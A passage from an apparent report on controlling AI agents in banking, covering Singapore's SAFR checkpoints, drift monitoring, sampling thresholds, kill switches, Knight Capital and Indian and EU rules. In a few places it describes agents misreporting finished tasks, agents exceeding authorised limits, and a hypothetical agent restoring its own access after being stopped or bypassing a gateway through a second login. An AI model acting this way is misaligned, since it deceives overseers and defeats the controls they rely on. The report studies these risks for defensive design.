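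Reversibility alone can't determine where break-points are needed, because a £1 payment to another bank is as hard to recall as one for £100,000. In its response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, the technology vendor Certavixx Technologies proposes classifying systems by reversibility, how much is at stake, how autonomous the system is, how closely it connects to others and how fast its effects spread.

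### Singapore's framework for checking each action

The most developed proposal for combining these checks is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a white paper that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published with banks and technology firms on 3 July 2026. SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that this industry proposal is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

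Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes the parts of such a break-point. Before an AI agent could refund a £45 fee, it would have to submit a "governance envelope", a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Software would then check the agent's identity against a register and block the request if the agent were not listed.

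Next, the software would look up the rules for refunds in a "controls repository". The rules can come from the bank's policies, the law, product terms or a customer's mandate. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) distinguishes exact checks, such as whether an action exceeds a limit, from checks that assess the quality of the evidence and often produce only a probability.

A "disposition engine" then applies the rules and denies the refund, escalates it to a person, executes it automatically or "observes" it. According to Fintech News Singapore, an observed action goes ahead but is flagged for monitoring. Observation is therefore not a break-point, and a bank shouldn't rely on it for actions that the bank can't reverse.

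Boksic lists five factors for adjusting these outcomes: reversibility, the amount of money, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and how unusual the action is. A £45 refund might go through automatically, but it might go to a person if 500 complaints with nearly identical wording had arrived that hour. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no existing system fully chose the level of oversight for each action. SAFR is an attempt to specify a system that does this.

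The white paper, as quoted by Boksic, also criticises banks for escalating cases to people through "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no audit record. A bank that adopts SAFR should therefore also decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For a large refund, it can usually hold the payment and pass the case to a second person.

Finally, an audit log records every decision, and nobody can alter it unnoticed. Each entry contains the envelope as the agent submitted it, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and the time spent at each stage. Those times would help a bank spot cases on which its reviewers spent only a few seconds.

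The envelope is the weakest part because much of it comes from the agent. Boksic reports that the white paper acknowledges that a sophisticated attack could produce a false but consistent account of what the agent did. Nannini and colleagues cite a test by Shapira and others in which agents reported finishing tasks when the system's state showed otherwise. The bank should therefore compare the envelope with its own ledger and with an independent record of the agent's requests. Boksic's employer, Treblle, sells software that keeps such records, but the argument applies to any supplier's records.

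Fintech News Singapore describes one installation in which the agent produces the record before each action, and another in which a gateway intercepts the agent's outgoing requests. The gateway should be harder to bypass, provided the agent has no other route to the payment system. It can confirm what the agent requested, but not whether the agent's stated reason was true.

Firms including Mastercard, Visa and the Singaporean bank OCBC contributed examples of SAFR in use. A-Team Insight's *MAS Moves Agentic AI Governance From Model Oversight to Runtime Control* says participants tested it in payments, compliance reviews and client work, but gives no figures for the errors it stopped or the delays it caused. The tests therefore show that firms can apply the framework to real tasks, but not how much harm it prevents.

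Some suppliers overstate SAFR's legal status. Affinidi, which sells controls for agents, calls SAFR's kind of control "the regulatory requirement", which contradicts the white paper. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) more cautiously predicts that MAS inspectors will ask about SAFR even though it is voluntary, because earlier voluntary frameworks in Singapore came to shape supervision. For now, MAS's proposed supervisory expectations are in separate guidelines, which it released for consultation in November 2025.

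### Holding one action while others continue

An agent often plans several actions at once, and a break-point on one doesn't have to stop the others. Suppose a customer complains that a shop charged them £240 twice, and mentions that they have lost their card. The agent plans to refund £240, email the customer a confirmation, close the complaint and order a new card. The refund is above £50, so a person has to approve it first. If the whole plan waits for that approval, the new card is delayed unnecessarily.

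Nannini and colleagues propose tracing the dependencies between actions, so that the process suspends only those that need the result of the held action and lets the others run. Here, the confirmation email waits because it needs the refund's reference number, while the order for the new card goes ahead.

Once a person has approved the refund, the software should recheck it and the actions that depend on it before releasing any of them, because the facts may have changed. If the shop has returned the £240 in the meantime, releasing the refund would pay the customer twice.

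The proposal is to suspend actions that need data from the held one, which is too narrow here. Closing the complaint requires no data from the refund, so the agent could close it while the customer was still waiting for the money. Staff might then forget the case. The bank has to write down such dependencies itself, for example with a rule that a complaint stays open until its refund has gone through or been refused.

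Two refunds can also affect each other without sharing any data, because they count towards the same cap. If a held refund doesn't count until someone approves it, the agent could use up the cap on other refunds while several are held, and approving those would then exceed the cap. The bank can avoid this by reserving each refund's amount when the agent proposes it, and releasing that amount if a person rejects the refund.

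The idea comes from a legal analysis, which did not test it in a working system. But it addresses a practical problem noted by Nannini and colleagues, which is that organisations have a reason to check less when a check holds up all the work waiting on it.

### What break-points cost

Even a well-placed break-point makes honest customers wait. A hold that protects against fraud can still leave someone without the refund they need to buy food that evening. The law also limits how long a bank may delay some payments.

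When a break-point sends cases to people, the wait can grow much faster than the number of cases. In the simplest model of a queue, with a single desk and cases that arrive at random, the average time from arrival to decision is

W = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the desk can decide in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. If staff can decide 10 refunds an hour and 9 arrive, customers wait an hour on average. If 9.5 arrive, they wait two hours. An increase of less than 6% in the number of cases has doubled the wait, and if arrivals reach 10 an hour the queue has no stable length at all.

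An outdated rule could easily cause such an increase. Suppose the bank raises a common fee from £45 to £55 and nobody updates the agent's £50 limit. Every refund of that fee now goes to staff. To clear the queue, they may start approving refunds without reading them, or a manager may raise the limit to £500. Either response would remove much of the limit's protection.

Some rules are wrong from the start. If the bank blocks refunds to accounts less than 90 days old because fraudsters often use new accounts, it will also refuse new customers whom it has overcharged. After ten such complaints, an employee might suspect that the rule is wrong, but software will keep applying it. Changing a rule therefore needs its own break-point. The bank can run the new rule on past cases, then apply it to a small share of customers before using it for everyone.

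The checking software can also fail. If every refund has to pass through it, the bank must decide whether a failure blocks all refunds (failing closed) or lets them through unchecked (failing open). Failing closed is usually better for refunds, because most customers can wait an hour, but for card payments in shops it could leave thousands of people unable to pay.

### Limits on customers' own agents

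A bank can design break-points for its own agents, but customers have begun to use agents too. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can manage a user's money. By mid-October, several US banks had restricted such agents at the point where they connect to the banks' systems.

Citigroup doesn't allow outside agents to log in to customers' accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts* (2026). Customers can still let approved data services read limited account information. Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments the agents authorise. It wants a person to approve money leaving an account.

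The security case for these limits is strong. National Law Review explains that an agent using a customer's password looks exactly like the customer to the bank. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. The bank therefore can't give the agent a £50 cap, although it could give one to its own refund agent.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* says some agents reportedly exceeded their instructions, but with no confirmed customer losses. Charles Schwab, a brokerage that also blocks outside agents, reports only 10 to 20 attempts a week.

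The restrictions also protect the banks' deposits. According to The Paypers, the chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that agents could automatically move households' idle cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%, compared with 0.1% for the average US checking account. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on those deposits would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The economist argued that losing these cheap deposits could also affect the lending they fund.

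For now, a bank that wants security and a bank that wants to keep its deposits would adopt the same policy, because blocking AI agents from moving money stops both rogue payments and deposit outflows. If banks could recognise agents reliably, the two motives would lead to different policies. A bank concerned only with security could let an agent prepare a transfer to a better savings account at another bank and ask the customer to confirm it in the app. A bank that refused even that would probably be trying to keep the deposits. Lohrfink makes a similar point in The Daily Upside, saying that friction keeps money in cash, which banks can lend out at higher rates.

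Schwab is developing a connection that would let AI agents read balances and do research but not move money. It plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to other software. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* notes that the block on moving money would come from the permissions Schwab sets, since the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only by itself.

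Other banks have relied on contracts. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November treat anything a customer's agent does as authorised by the customer. Citigroup has since made customers responsible for what their agents do, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. Such terms are not break-points, because they don't delay any payment. If an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong person, the money still leaves the account, and the customer is more likely to bear the loss.

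## Noticing that an AI step has failed

A break-point can hold a refund above £50, but it won't show that an agent has begun approving the wrong refunds below £50. An alarm for systems that stop or slow down won't detect this silent failure either, because the agent keeps answering on time. Engineers call a similar problem in large computer systems "grey failure", in which a component neither fully works nor fully fails. Shelby argues that AI makes grey failure the normal case.

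Suppose a bank's fraud model scores 500,000 payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent and worth £150 on average (figures are illustrative). The model catches 80% of the frauds, so 200 get through and cost £30,000 a day. In its training data, the few customers who often paid strangers were mostly small traders, whom fraudsters rarely targeted, so the model treats frequent new payees as a sign of safety. Then a resale app becomes popular, and ordinary customers start paying strangers every week. The model gives payments from their accounts low fraud scores, including payments made by fraudsters.

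Three months later, the model catches only 60% of frauds, and losses have doubled to £60,000 a day. Yet it still scores every payment within 50 milliseconds and has been available 99.99% of the time. It also holds fewer genuine payments, so complaints have fallen. A manager who sees only speed, availability and complaints would think the service had improved.

Researchers call this kind of change "drift". If X is the data the model receives about a payment and Y is whether the payment is fraudulent, P(X) describes how common each kind of payment is, and P(Y | X) is the chance that a given kind is fraudulent. The resale app changed both. More payments now come from customers who often pay strangers, and those payments are more likely to be fraudulent than before.

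The bank can see a change in the payments themselves (P(X)) immediately, because it has the inputs. It can confirm a change in how likely a given kind of payment is to be fraudulent (P(Y | X)) only after learning which payments were fraudulent. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls this wait a "blind period" and notes that fraudsters exploit it by making their payments resemble genuine ones.

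### Evidence from fraud and credit data

In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of a public set of transactions and ran it unchanged on the rest, split into four periods. Its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds it caught with the share of its alerts that were right, fell from 0.27 in the first period to 0.20 in the last, where a perfect score is 1. Detectors retrained on later data did slightly better but also got worse over time.

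A detector that scores 0.27 is poor to begin with, and fraud also became rarer between the first and last periods, which tends to lower the score. The study's more useful finding is that the same shifts in inputs can harm one model and leave another almost unaffected. Between 54% and 70% of the inputs shifted significantly in each period, yet a different kind of model trained on the same early data showed no significant loss of performance.

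Credit models may be steadier. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no strong evidence that the link between borrowers' data and their risk had changed. However, its tests responded clearly only when the researchers added a strong artificial shift, so they could have missed a moderate one. The models' ranking of borrowers stayed stable, but their raw probabilities were often wrong. For example, 8% of the loans that a model gave a 5% chance of default might default. A bank that lends to the best-ranked 60% of applicants could ignore this, but one that lends to everybody with a predicted chance of default below 6% would take on too much risk.

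Neither study followed a live bank, so they can't show how long staff would take to notice a failure. Live data are often private. For example, Solozobov cites a 2025 study of degrading fraud models that used Mastercard data unavailable to other researchers. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, warns of a "quiet disaster" in which a drifting model makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. He runs an AI company and gives no example of a bank where this happened. A live case with dates for when the errors began and when the bank noticed would be much stronger evidence, but none of these works documents one.

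### When the supplier changes the model

A model can also get worse when its supplier replaces it. Suppose a bank uses a supplier's language model to read customers' messages and move reports of fraud to the front of the queue. The supplier installs a new version overnight, which treats "I don't recognise this payment" as a question about statements. Customers who need their cards blocked then wait behind people asking about opening hours. Checks on availability and inputs miss the failure, because every message still gets a label within a second and customers are writing the same kinds of messages as before.

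Shelby acknowledges that this is harder to detect than drift in a model the bank runs itself, because the bank can't see inside the supplier's system. Agents have more parts that can change. Hsu and colleagues note that an agent's risks also change when it gains tools or its login permissions change, even if nobody at the bank has decided to give it more power.

The Reserve Bank of India's June 2026 draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* would have lenders consider how suppliers' updates might change a model's behaviour. Lenders' continuity plans would cover a model whose performance declines as well as one that stops working.

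### When every step is right and the result is wrong

An agent can fail without taking any step that looks wrong. Suppose an agent repairs failed salary payments, and the bank's procedure is to resend any payment that remains unconfirmed after ten minutes. The agent resends one such payment, but the original had gone through and only its confirmation was late, so the employee is paid twice. A reviewer who checks the log entry by entry will find that the agent followed the procedure at every step.

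The bank could catch this by comparing the money that left the employer's account with what the employer asked it to pay. For other agents, it could check what has happened to each customer over several hours. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?* describes a fraud with a similar pattern. A thief uses a stolen card to buy a $4 coffee, a travel top-up and a small subscription, none of which breaks a fraud rule. By 3 a.m., nearly $50,000 has moved through three e-wallets. The thief is not an AI agent, but checking one action at a time would miss both problems.

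### A tolerance for wrong answers

A bank also has to decide how many wrong answers count as a failure of the service. UK rules require an impact tolerance to include a length of time. The PRA's *Impact tolerances* allows banks to add other measures, such as the number or value of interrupted transactions. It doesn't mention wrong answers from a model that is still running, so Shelby's proposal to include correctness goes further than the PRA's examples.

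The proposal still fits the purpose of the rules. According to Protiviti (2022), the UK authorities' examples of serious harm to customers include the loss of data integrity. The PRA also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance if the bank can't be sure the underlying data are right.

A correctness tolerance should state which errors count, over how many cases, and whom they may harm. A tolerance of "at least 99% accurate" would be useless for the fraud model. Only 1,000 of its 500,000 daily payments are fraudulent, so a model that let every payment through would be 99.8% accurate. The bank should instead set separate limits for missed frauds and for genuine payments held by mistake.

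An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose an AI system closes 12,000 fraud alerts a day and gets 60 of them wrong, or 0.5%. If all 60 belong to customers over 80, who account for 600 of the alerts, the error rate for that group is 10%. The bank might therefore set a tolerance like this one, with illustrative limits:

- **Errors:** the AI wrongly closes no more than 2% of alerts.
- **Cases:** the bank measures this over all the alerts closed in any four days.
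- **People:** the rate stays below 4% for every age group, and no more than 20 customers lose over £1,000.

The bank should measure the length of a silent failure from when the errors began, which it may have to work out from its records. If it counted from when staff noticed, worse monitoring would make the tolerance easier to meet.

A correctness tolerance also changes managers' incentives. A manager judged only on hours of outage will be tempted to leave a faulty model on, because switching it off can cause an outage that counts towards the time limit, while leaving it on uses up none of that limit.

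### Signals and their delays

A bank can watch several signals, but the fastest ones say little about whether the answers are right.

| Signal | Typical delay | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts in inputs | Minutes to a day | New customer habits, broken data | A supplier's new model, fraud that resembles genuine payments |
| Known test cases | Minutes to hours | A changed or broken model | Changes in customers' behaviour |
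| Comparison with a simpler model | Minutes to a day | A sudden rise in disagreements | Errors that both models make |
| Human checks of a sample | About a day | Errors that staff can recognise | Rare errors |
| Customer complaints | Days to weeks | Harm that customers notice | Harm that they don't notice or report |
| True outcomes | Days or weeks for fraud, months for loans | Decisions that turned out wrong | Recent errors |

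*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) explains that checks using only inputs can run immediately, while any measure of accuracy has to wait until the bank knows the right answers.

Banks often measure shifts in inputs with the Population Stability Index (PSI). They divide cases into groups and compare each group's old share, o, with its new share, n:

PSI = Σ (n − o) × ln(n ÷ o)

Suppose customers who often pay strangers used to make 5% of payments and now make 12%. Other customers' share has fallen from 95% to 88%, so the PSI is 0.061 + 0.005, or about 0.07. Solozobov reports that banks typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this threshold has no theoretical basis. In this example, the PSI is well below 0.2 even though the share of payments made by customers who often pay strangers has more than doubled and the fraud model is missing twice as many frauds.

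The index can also cause false alarms. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a change in one very small group can dominate the result. Even a real shift may be harmless. In loan data examined by *CredWise* (2026), the PSI for the share of available credit that borrowers were using rose from 0.10 in 2017 to 0.33 in 2018, measured against earlier years. The paper cautions that this rise alone doesn't show that the model got worse.

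Statistical tests have a similar weakness, because even a trivial shift can be statistically significant across millions of payments. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in which every test for shifted data was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

Test cases with known answers are the best quick check on a supplier. The bank could mix 200 old messages into the live queue each morning and remove them before staff act on them. If the model normally labels about 196 correctly and one morning labels only 171 correctly, something has changed (these figures are illustrative). A language model may answer the same message differently on different days, so the bank has to measure the normal variation first. But a fraud model that hasn't changed will keep passing the same tests even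 while the resale app makes it miss more frauds, so the bank needs to keep adding recent confirmed cases.

A simpler model, such as the old fixed rules, can run beside the AI without affecting any payments. If the two usually disagree on 3% of payments and the figure rises to 8%, staff should investigate, although the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Solozobov lists disagreement between models as one of seven kinds of signal a bank could use during the blind period. He tested three of the seven on public fraud data with artificial drift added. Together they detected drift every time the inputs changed, but missed it when only the relationship between the inputs and fraud changed. No method that uses only inputs could have detected that change.

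Complaints can make missed fraud look rarer than it is, because customers often ring within minutes about a held payment but may not check their statement for weeks after a fraudster takes their money. Early information about outcomes has the same bias. Staff contact customers about held payments and learn that day whether they were fraudulent, but usually learn about a missed fraud only when the victim reports it. If the fraud model's catch rate had fallen suddenly from 80% to 60% and reports took four weeks, the bank would have lost an extra £840,000 before the first reports arrived.

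Errors in lending decisions take much longer to notice. *A two-stage model for dealing with temporal degradation of credit scoring* (2014) used data from a Brazilian lender that counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell at least 60 days behind during the first year. The lender therefore needed a full year to learn how many of the loans it made in a given month were bad.

### How many cases to check

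Checking a sample by hand is usually the quickest way to get direct evidence that live decisions are wrong. Suppose staff re-examine 150 of the 12,000 alerts that the AI closes each day, and the bank accepts an error rate of 0.5% but treats 2% as a failure. At a 2% error rate, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%, but at the acceptable rate of 0.5% it is still 53%. An alarm triggered by a single error would therefore go off on about half of the days when the error rate was acceptable. Requiring more errors to trigger the alarm reduces false alarms but makes the bank more likely to miss a real failure.

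| Rule for raising the alarm | False alarm at 0.5% errors | Detection at 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 error in 150 cases | 53% | 95% |
| At least 2 errors in 150 cases | 17% | 80% |
| At least 3 errors in 150 cases | 4% | 58% |
| At least 7 errors in 600 cases | 3% | 96% |

Checking 600 cases instead of 150 gives much better results, but at four minutes each, it takes 40 hours of work instead of 10. The bank could instead combine the results of 150 checks a day over four days, but a serious fault might then continue for most of that time.

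With the three-error rule, the bank has a 58% chance of detecting the failure on the first day and about an 82% chance within two days. Repeating the test also raises the chance of at least one false alarm, from 4% on a single day to about 71% over a 30-day month. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, 2025), written at American Express, describes controlling false alarms as extremely challenging when a bank repeatedly checks very large datasets without knowing the true outcomes. Tan's proposed method performed well in simulations, which are weaker evidence than a trial on live payments.

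The table's figures hold only if staff recognise every error they see. If they recognise 60%, a true error rate of 2% will look like 1.2%, and the three-error rule will detect the failure on only 27% of days. Before relying on the table, a bank should use planted cases to measure how many errors its checkers miss.

### Stopping too often or too late

Meghji argues that the real question about a kill switch is "would you know when to?" When to stop the AI depends on the cost of stopping it late and the cost of stopping it unnecessarily. When the error rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, the AI wrongly closes an extra 180 alerts a day. If each costs the bank £100, it loses £18,000 more for every day the fault continues. These figures are again illustrative.

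On average, the one-error rule would detect the fault about 16 hours sooner than the three-error rule and save about £12,000. But it would raise about 193 false alarms in a year without faults, compared with 15 under the three-error rule. If such a fault happens once a year, the one-error rule is worthwhile only if each false alarm costs less than about £68. That amount might pay for an analyst to investigate one alert, but not for stopping the AI and moving its work to staff.

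The bank should therefore use one threshold for investigating and a stricter one for stopping. For example, if staff find three errors among the day's 150 cases, they could check another 450 and stop the AI only if the total reaches seven errors. The chance of stopping it unnecessarily would fall from 4% to about 1% a day, while the chance of stopping a faulty system that day would fall only from 58% to 57%. The extra checks would take 30 hours of work, so the bank would need about five people available at short notice. It also has to decide in advance who may stop the AI and what will replace it.

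A bank's response should depend on the signal. A high population stability index (PSI) justifies only an investigation, because the shift it measures may be harmless. The bank should stop an agent after one confirmed case of moving money without permission.

Staff also need to find the cause of the errors before they retrain the model. Suppose a software update leaves the merchant's country blank on every payment. The fraud model's errors will rise much as they would if criminals had changed their methods. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* warns that a monitor that tracks only the error rate may not distinguish the two causes. If the bank retrained the model on the faulty data, the model would learn to ignore the country and would keep ignoring it after someone had fixed the update.

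## Kill switches

Once staff have confirmed that an AI system is doing harm, they need a kill switch to stop it from acting. The switch may be a button on a manager's screen or a software rule that cuts off an agent when its refunds pass a limit. Its designers have to decide what it stops, what triggers it, who may use it, how fast it works and what it leaves running.

| What the switch stops | Illustrative example | What keeps running |
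|---|---|---|
| One action | A £600 refund to a new card | The agent's other refunds |
| One agent | The refund agent | Refunds by staff, and every other agent |
| One model | The language model behind both the refund agent and the software that sorts complaints | Steps that use other models |
| One supplier | Every model from Supplier M | Steps that don't depend on Supplier M |
| One service | All payments out of current accounts | Incoming payments and balance checks |
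| One market | All firms' trading in a share | Trading in other shares |

A narrow switch disrupts fewer other services, so staff will use it more readily, but they have to know where the fault is. If the language model is faulty and staff stop only the refund agent, the same model will go on sorting complaints wrongly. A bank therefore needs switches ranging from narrow to broad, and it needs its dependency map to see which services each one would stop. At the invented bank, cutting off Supplier M would close both the app and the telephone line.

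A person or software can trigger a kill switch. Automatic triggers suit clear evidence, such as an agent trying to pay an account it has no permission to pay. A person should judge ambiguous signals, using thresholds the bank has already set for when to investigate and when to stop the agent.

Customers, as well as staff, can have a kill switch. In November 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), proposed a "Stop Switch" that would let customers block payments out of their accounts, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). A customer who saw money leaving could use it without first working out whether a thief or a faulty AI agent was responsible. Business Today reports that an earlier RBI discussion paper drew on a similar facility in Singapore and noted that such a switch might be hard for banks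 to build and for customers to use.

### Cutting off the ability to act

A bank can stop an agent by withdrawing the credentials it uses to log in to other systems, but this may not work immediately. Software often receives a temporary pass, called a token, so that it doesn't have to log in for every request. If the payment system accepts each token until it expires, an agent with a 15-minute token could keep making payments for up to 15 minutes after staff close its account. The payment system should check for cancelled tokens, or the bank should issue tokens that expire within seconds.

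Closing a gateway is usually quicker. If all the agent's requests to the payment system go through one piece of software, that software can block them immediately. But the agent may have another route, such as a second login or another agent it has started, so the bank has to look for these before it relies on the gateway.

The bank can also reroute the work to fixed rules or staff, which keeps the service going if the rules and staff are ready.

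None of these methods stops a payment that the agent has approved but that is still in a queue, so the switch should freeze the queue too. The switch also needs a rule for half-finished work. Stopping an agent that has taken money from one account but not yet added it to another would leave the customer short, so the payment software should finish or reverse the transfer without the agent.

The agent must not be able to change the switch. In tests during 2026, AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. Even an agent with a harmless task could undo a stop. For example, an agent that repairs failed payments might treat its own loss of access as another fault and, if its login lets it change permissions, restore that access. The bank should therefore keep the gateway's settings, the agent's credentials and the record of whether the switch is on in systems that the agent can't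 alter.

The switch also has to work when other systems fail. If managers reach it through Firm A's login software, an outage at Supplier M could lock them out. In case the switch itself breaks, the gateway can require fresh permission for the agent every 30 seconds and refuse its requests if none arrives. A fault in the switch would then stop an agent that is working properly, which matters more for card payments than for refunds.

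A bank may not have the power to shut off AI in software it buys. It can block its own connection to a supplier's model, but it can't remove a model built into a product without losing the product. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, point out that a named owner inside the bank has no real authority if the supplier's contract never granted it, and that older software agreements typically didn't. Both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks. They advise banks to seek contract terms that require suppliers to report incidents promptly and pass on complaints that suggest the AI is failing.

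### What each minute costs

A bank can estimate the loss from a faulty system before it stops:

loss = actions per minute × minutes to notice, decide and stop × share wrong × loss per error × share not recovered

Suppose an AI system releases 2,000 payments a minute, and a fault makes 20% of them wrong. Each wrong payment is worth £500, and the bank fails to recover 40% of the money (all figures in this example are illustrative). Over five minutes, the loss is

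2,000 × 5 × 0.2 × £500 × 0.4 = £400,000

If the bank stops the system within one minute, the loss is £80,000.

The five minutes might include two to notice the problem, two to decide what to do and one to stop the AI. Making the switch instant would save £80,000. Letting the manager on duty act without phoning anyone could save up to £160,000, and would probably cost much less to arrange.

Freezing the queue can reduce the loss further. If approved payments wait three minutes before leaving the bank, only those from the fault's first two minutes will have gone out by the time staff act. A switch that stops both the AI and the queue would limit the loss to £160,000, compared with £400,000 if it stopped only the AI and the queued payments still went out.

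The formula treats the unrecovered share as fixed, which probably understates the losses of slow banks. The share tends to rise with delay because recipients have more time to move the money on. If it reached 60% when the bank took ten minutes, the loss would be £1.2 million, three times as much for twice the delay.

Stopping a model quickly matters far less in a silent failure. The fraud model in the previous section eventually let through an extra £30,000 of fraud a day. Stopping it four minutes sooner would save about £83, but noticing the failure a month sooner could save hundreds of thousands of pounds, so a bank with such a model should spend its money on monitoring.

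### Knight Capital in 2012

The best-known failure to stop an automated financial system in time happened on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost control of the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The failure didn't involve AI, but Meghji cites it as a warning about agents in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which puts the loss at $440 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) October 2013 order against Knight puts the loss at more than $460 million and explains how the failure happened.

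Knight was updating its order-routing software for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.

When the market opened, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated the old function. The function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had traded enough shares, but an earlier software change had disconnected it from the code that counted them. While handling 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes.

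Knight's best chance to prevent the loss came before the market opened. From about 8 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 emails containing an error message about the old function. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Knight would have avoided the loss if someone had understood them and kept the router out of the market.

After the market opened, an automatic limit could have acted fastest. The unwanted shares were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to automated controls on the firm's exposure. The router could therefore keep sending orders after the account passed its limit.

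A person with a kill switch could then have limited the loss. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident, and its engineers searched for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers too. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have been safer than trying to repair it during trading. Knight lost about $10 million per minute, so stopping after five minutes might have kept the loss to around $50 million. This is a rough estimate, because the final loss depended on what Knight got for the shares afterwards.

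### What trading rules require

The SEC found that Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in 2010, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price or size, or because they appear to be duplicates. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks. The rule relies mainly on limits that apply before an order reaches the market, and doesn't specifically require a kill switch.

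Under Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Article 15 requires limits on the price, value, volume and number of orders, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

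The EU regulation also requires monitoring systems to raise alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Compliance staff must have access to the kill switch or direct contact with somebody who does, and the firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

These rules cover trading, including banks' own trading, but not payments or lending. Their value caps, duplicate checks and throttles on repeated actions would work almost unchanged for an AI agent that releases payments. The duty to trace orders is worth copying too, because a bank can't pick out the payments it needs to hold unless it records which AI system approved each one.

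The power to cancel is less useful in payments than in trading. A trading firm can cancel an order until somebody accepts it, but an instant payment usually reaches the recipient within seconds, which leaves almost nothing to cancel. Halting payments can also do more harm to others. A trading firm that halts its own algorithm mostly loses its own business, and other firms continue to trade. A bank that halts payments can stop an employer from paying wages, so it has a greater need for narrow kill switches and a fallback.

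In lending, the closest equivalents to an unexecuted order are a loan offer the customer hasn't accepted and a refusal the bank hasn't sent. A bank could usefully freeze both, but an alert within five seconds can't reveal a bad loan.

Debt collection looks more like trading, because an agent can send thousands of demands before anyone reads a reply. Meghji gives the example of an agent that puts customers in the wrong category and starts collecting from them at machine speed. A kill switch could not recall messages already sent, but a throttle would limit how many people received a frightening one by mistake.

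### The Reserve Bank of India's guidance

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) has made one of the clearest requests for kill switches by a banking regulator. Paragraph 60 of its June 2026 draft said that lenders should establish "robust human oversight" of AI models, through measures such as "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements". It also asked for periodic human reviews of outputs, and for overseers with enough expertise to challenge a model.

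The draft set no time limit for stopping a model and didn't specify what should trigger a stop or who should be responsible for it. Business Today reported that lenders would have to be able to deactivate any model "instantly", but the draft's provision on kill switches doesn't use that word. A lender that needed an hour to switch off a model would therefore not have contradicted the wording, although it might have struggled to argue that its oversight was robust.

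The guidance became final on 3 December 2026. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that it still includes kill switches, but that the RBI set no implementation date and declined suggestions to prescribe a uniform standard for the switches. Lenders should apply the principles in proportion to a model's use and risk. Kumari's *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the final text also adds safeguards, including human oversight, for AI that can start and carry out actions by itself.

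The final guidance's definition of a model excludes fixed-rule systems that use no statistical or similar techniques. Software like Knight's router would probably be excluded, although the Mint report says lenders must still manage the risks of such systems where they matter to the business. A bank would be wise to give these systems kill switches anyway, because a fixed rule can repeat an error as quickly as an AI model can.

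Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to stop high-risk systems. This requirement is binding law, though its application to those systems has been delayed. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that the Act's oversight provisions fit agents poorly because companies intend agents to work largely without human involvement.

### How many banks have a kill switch

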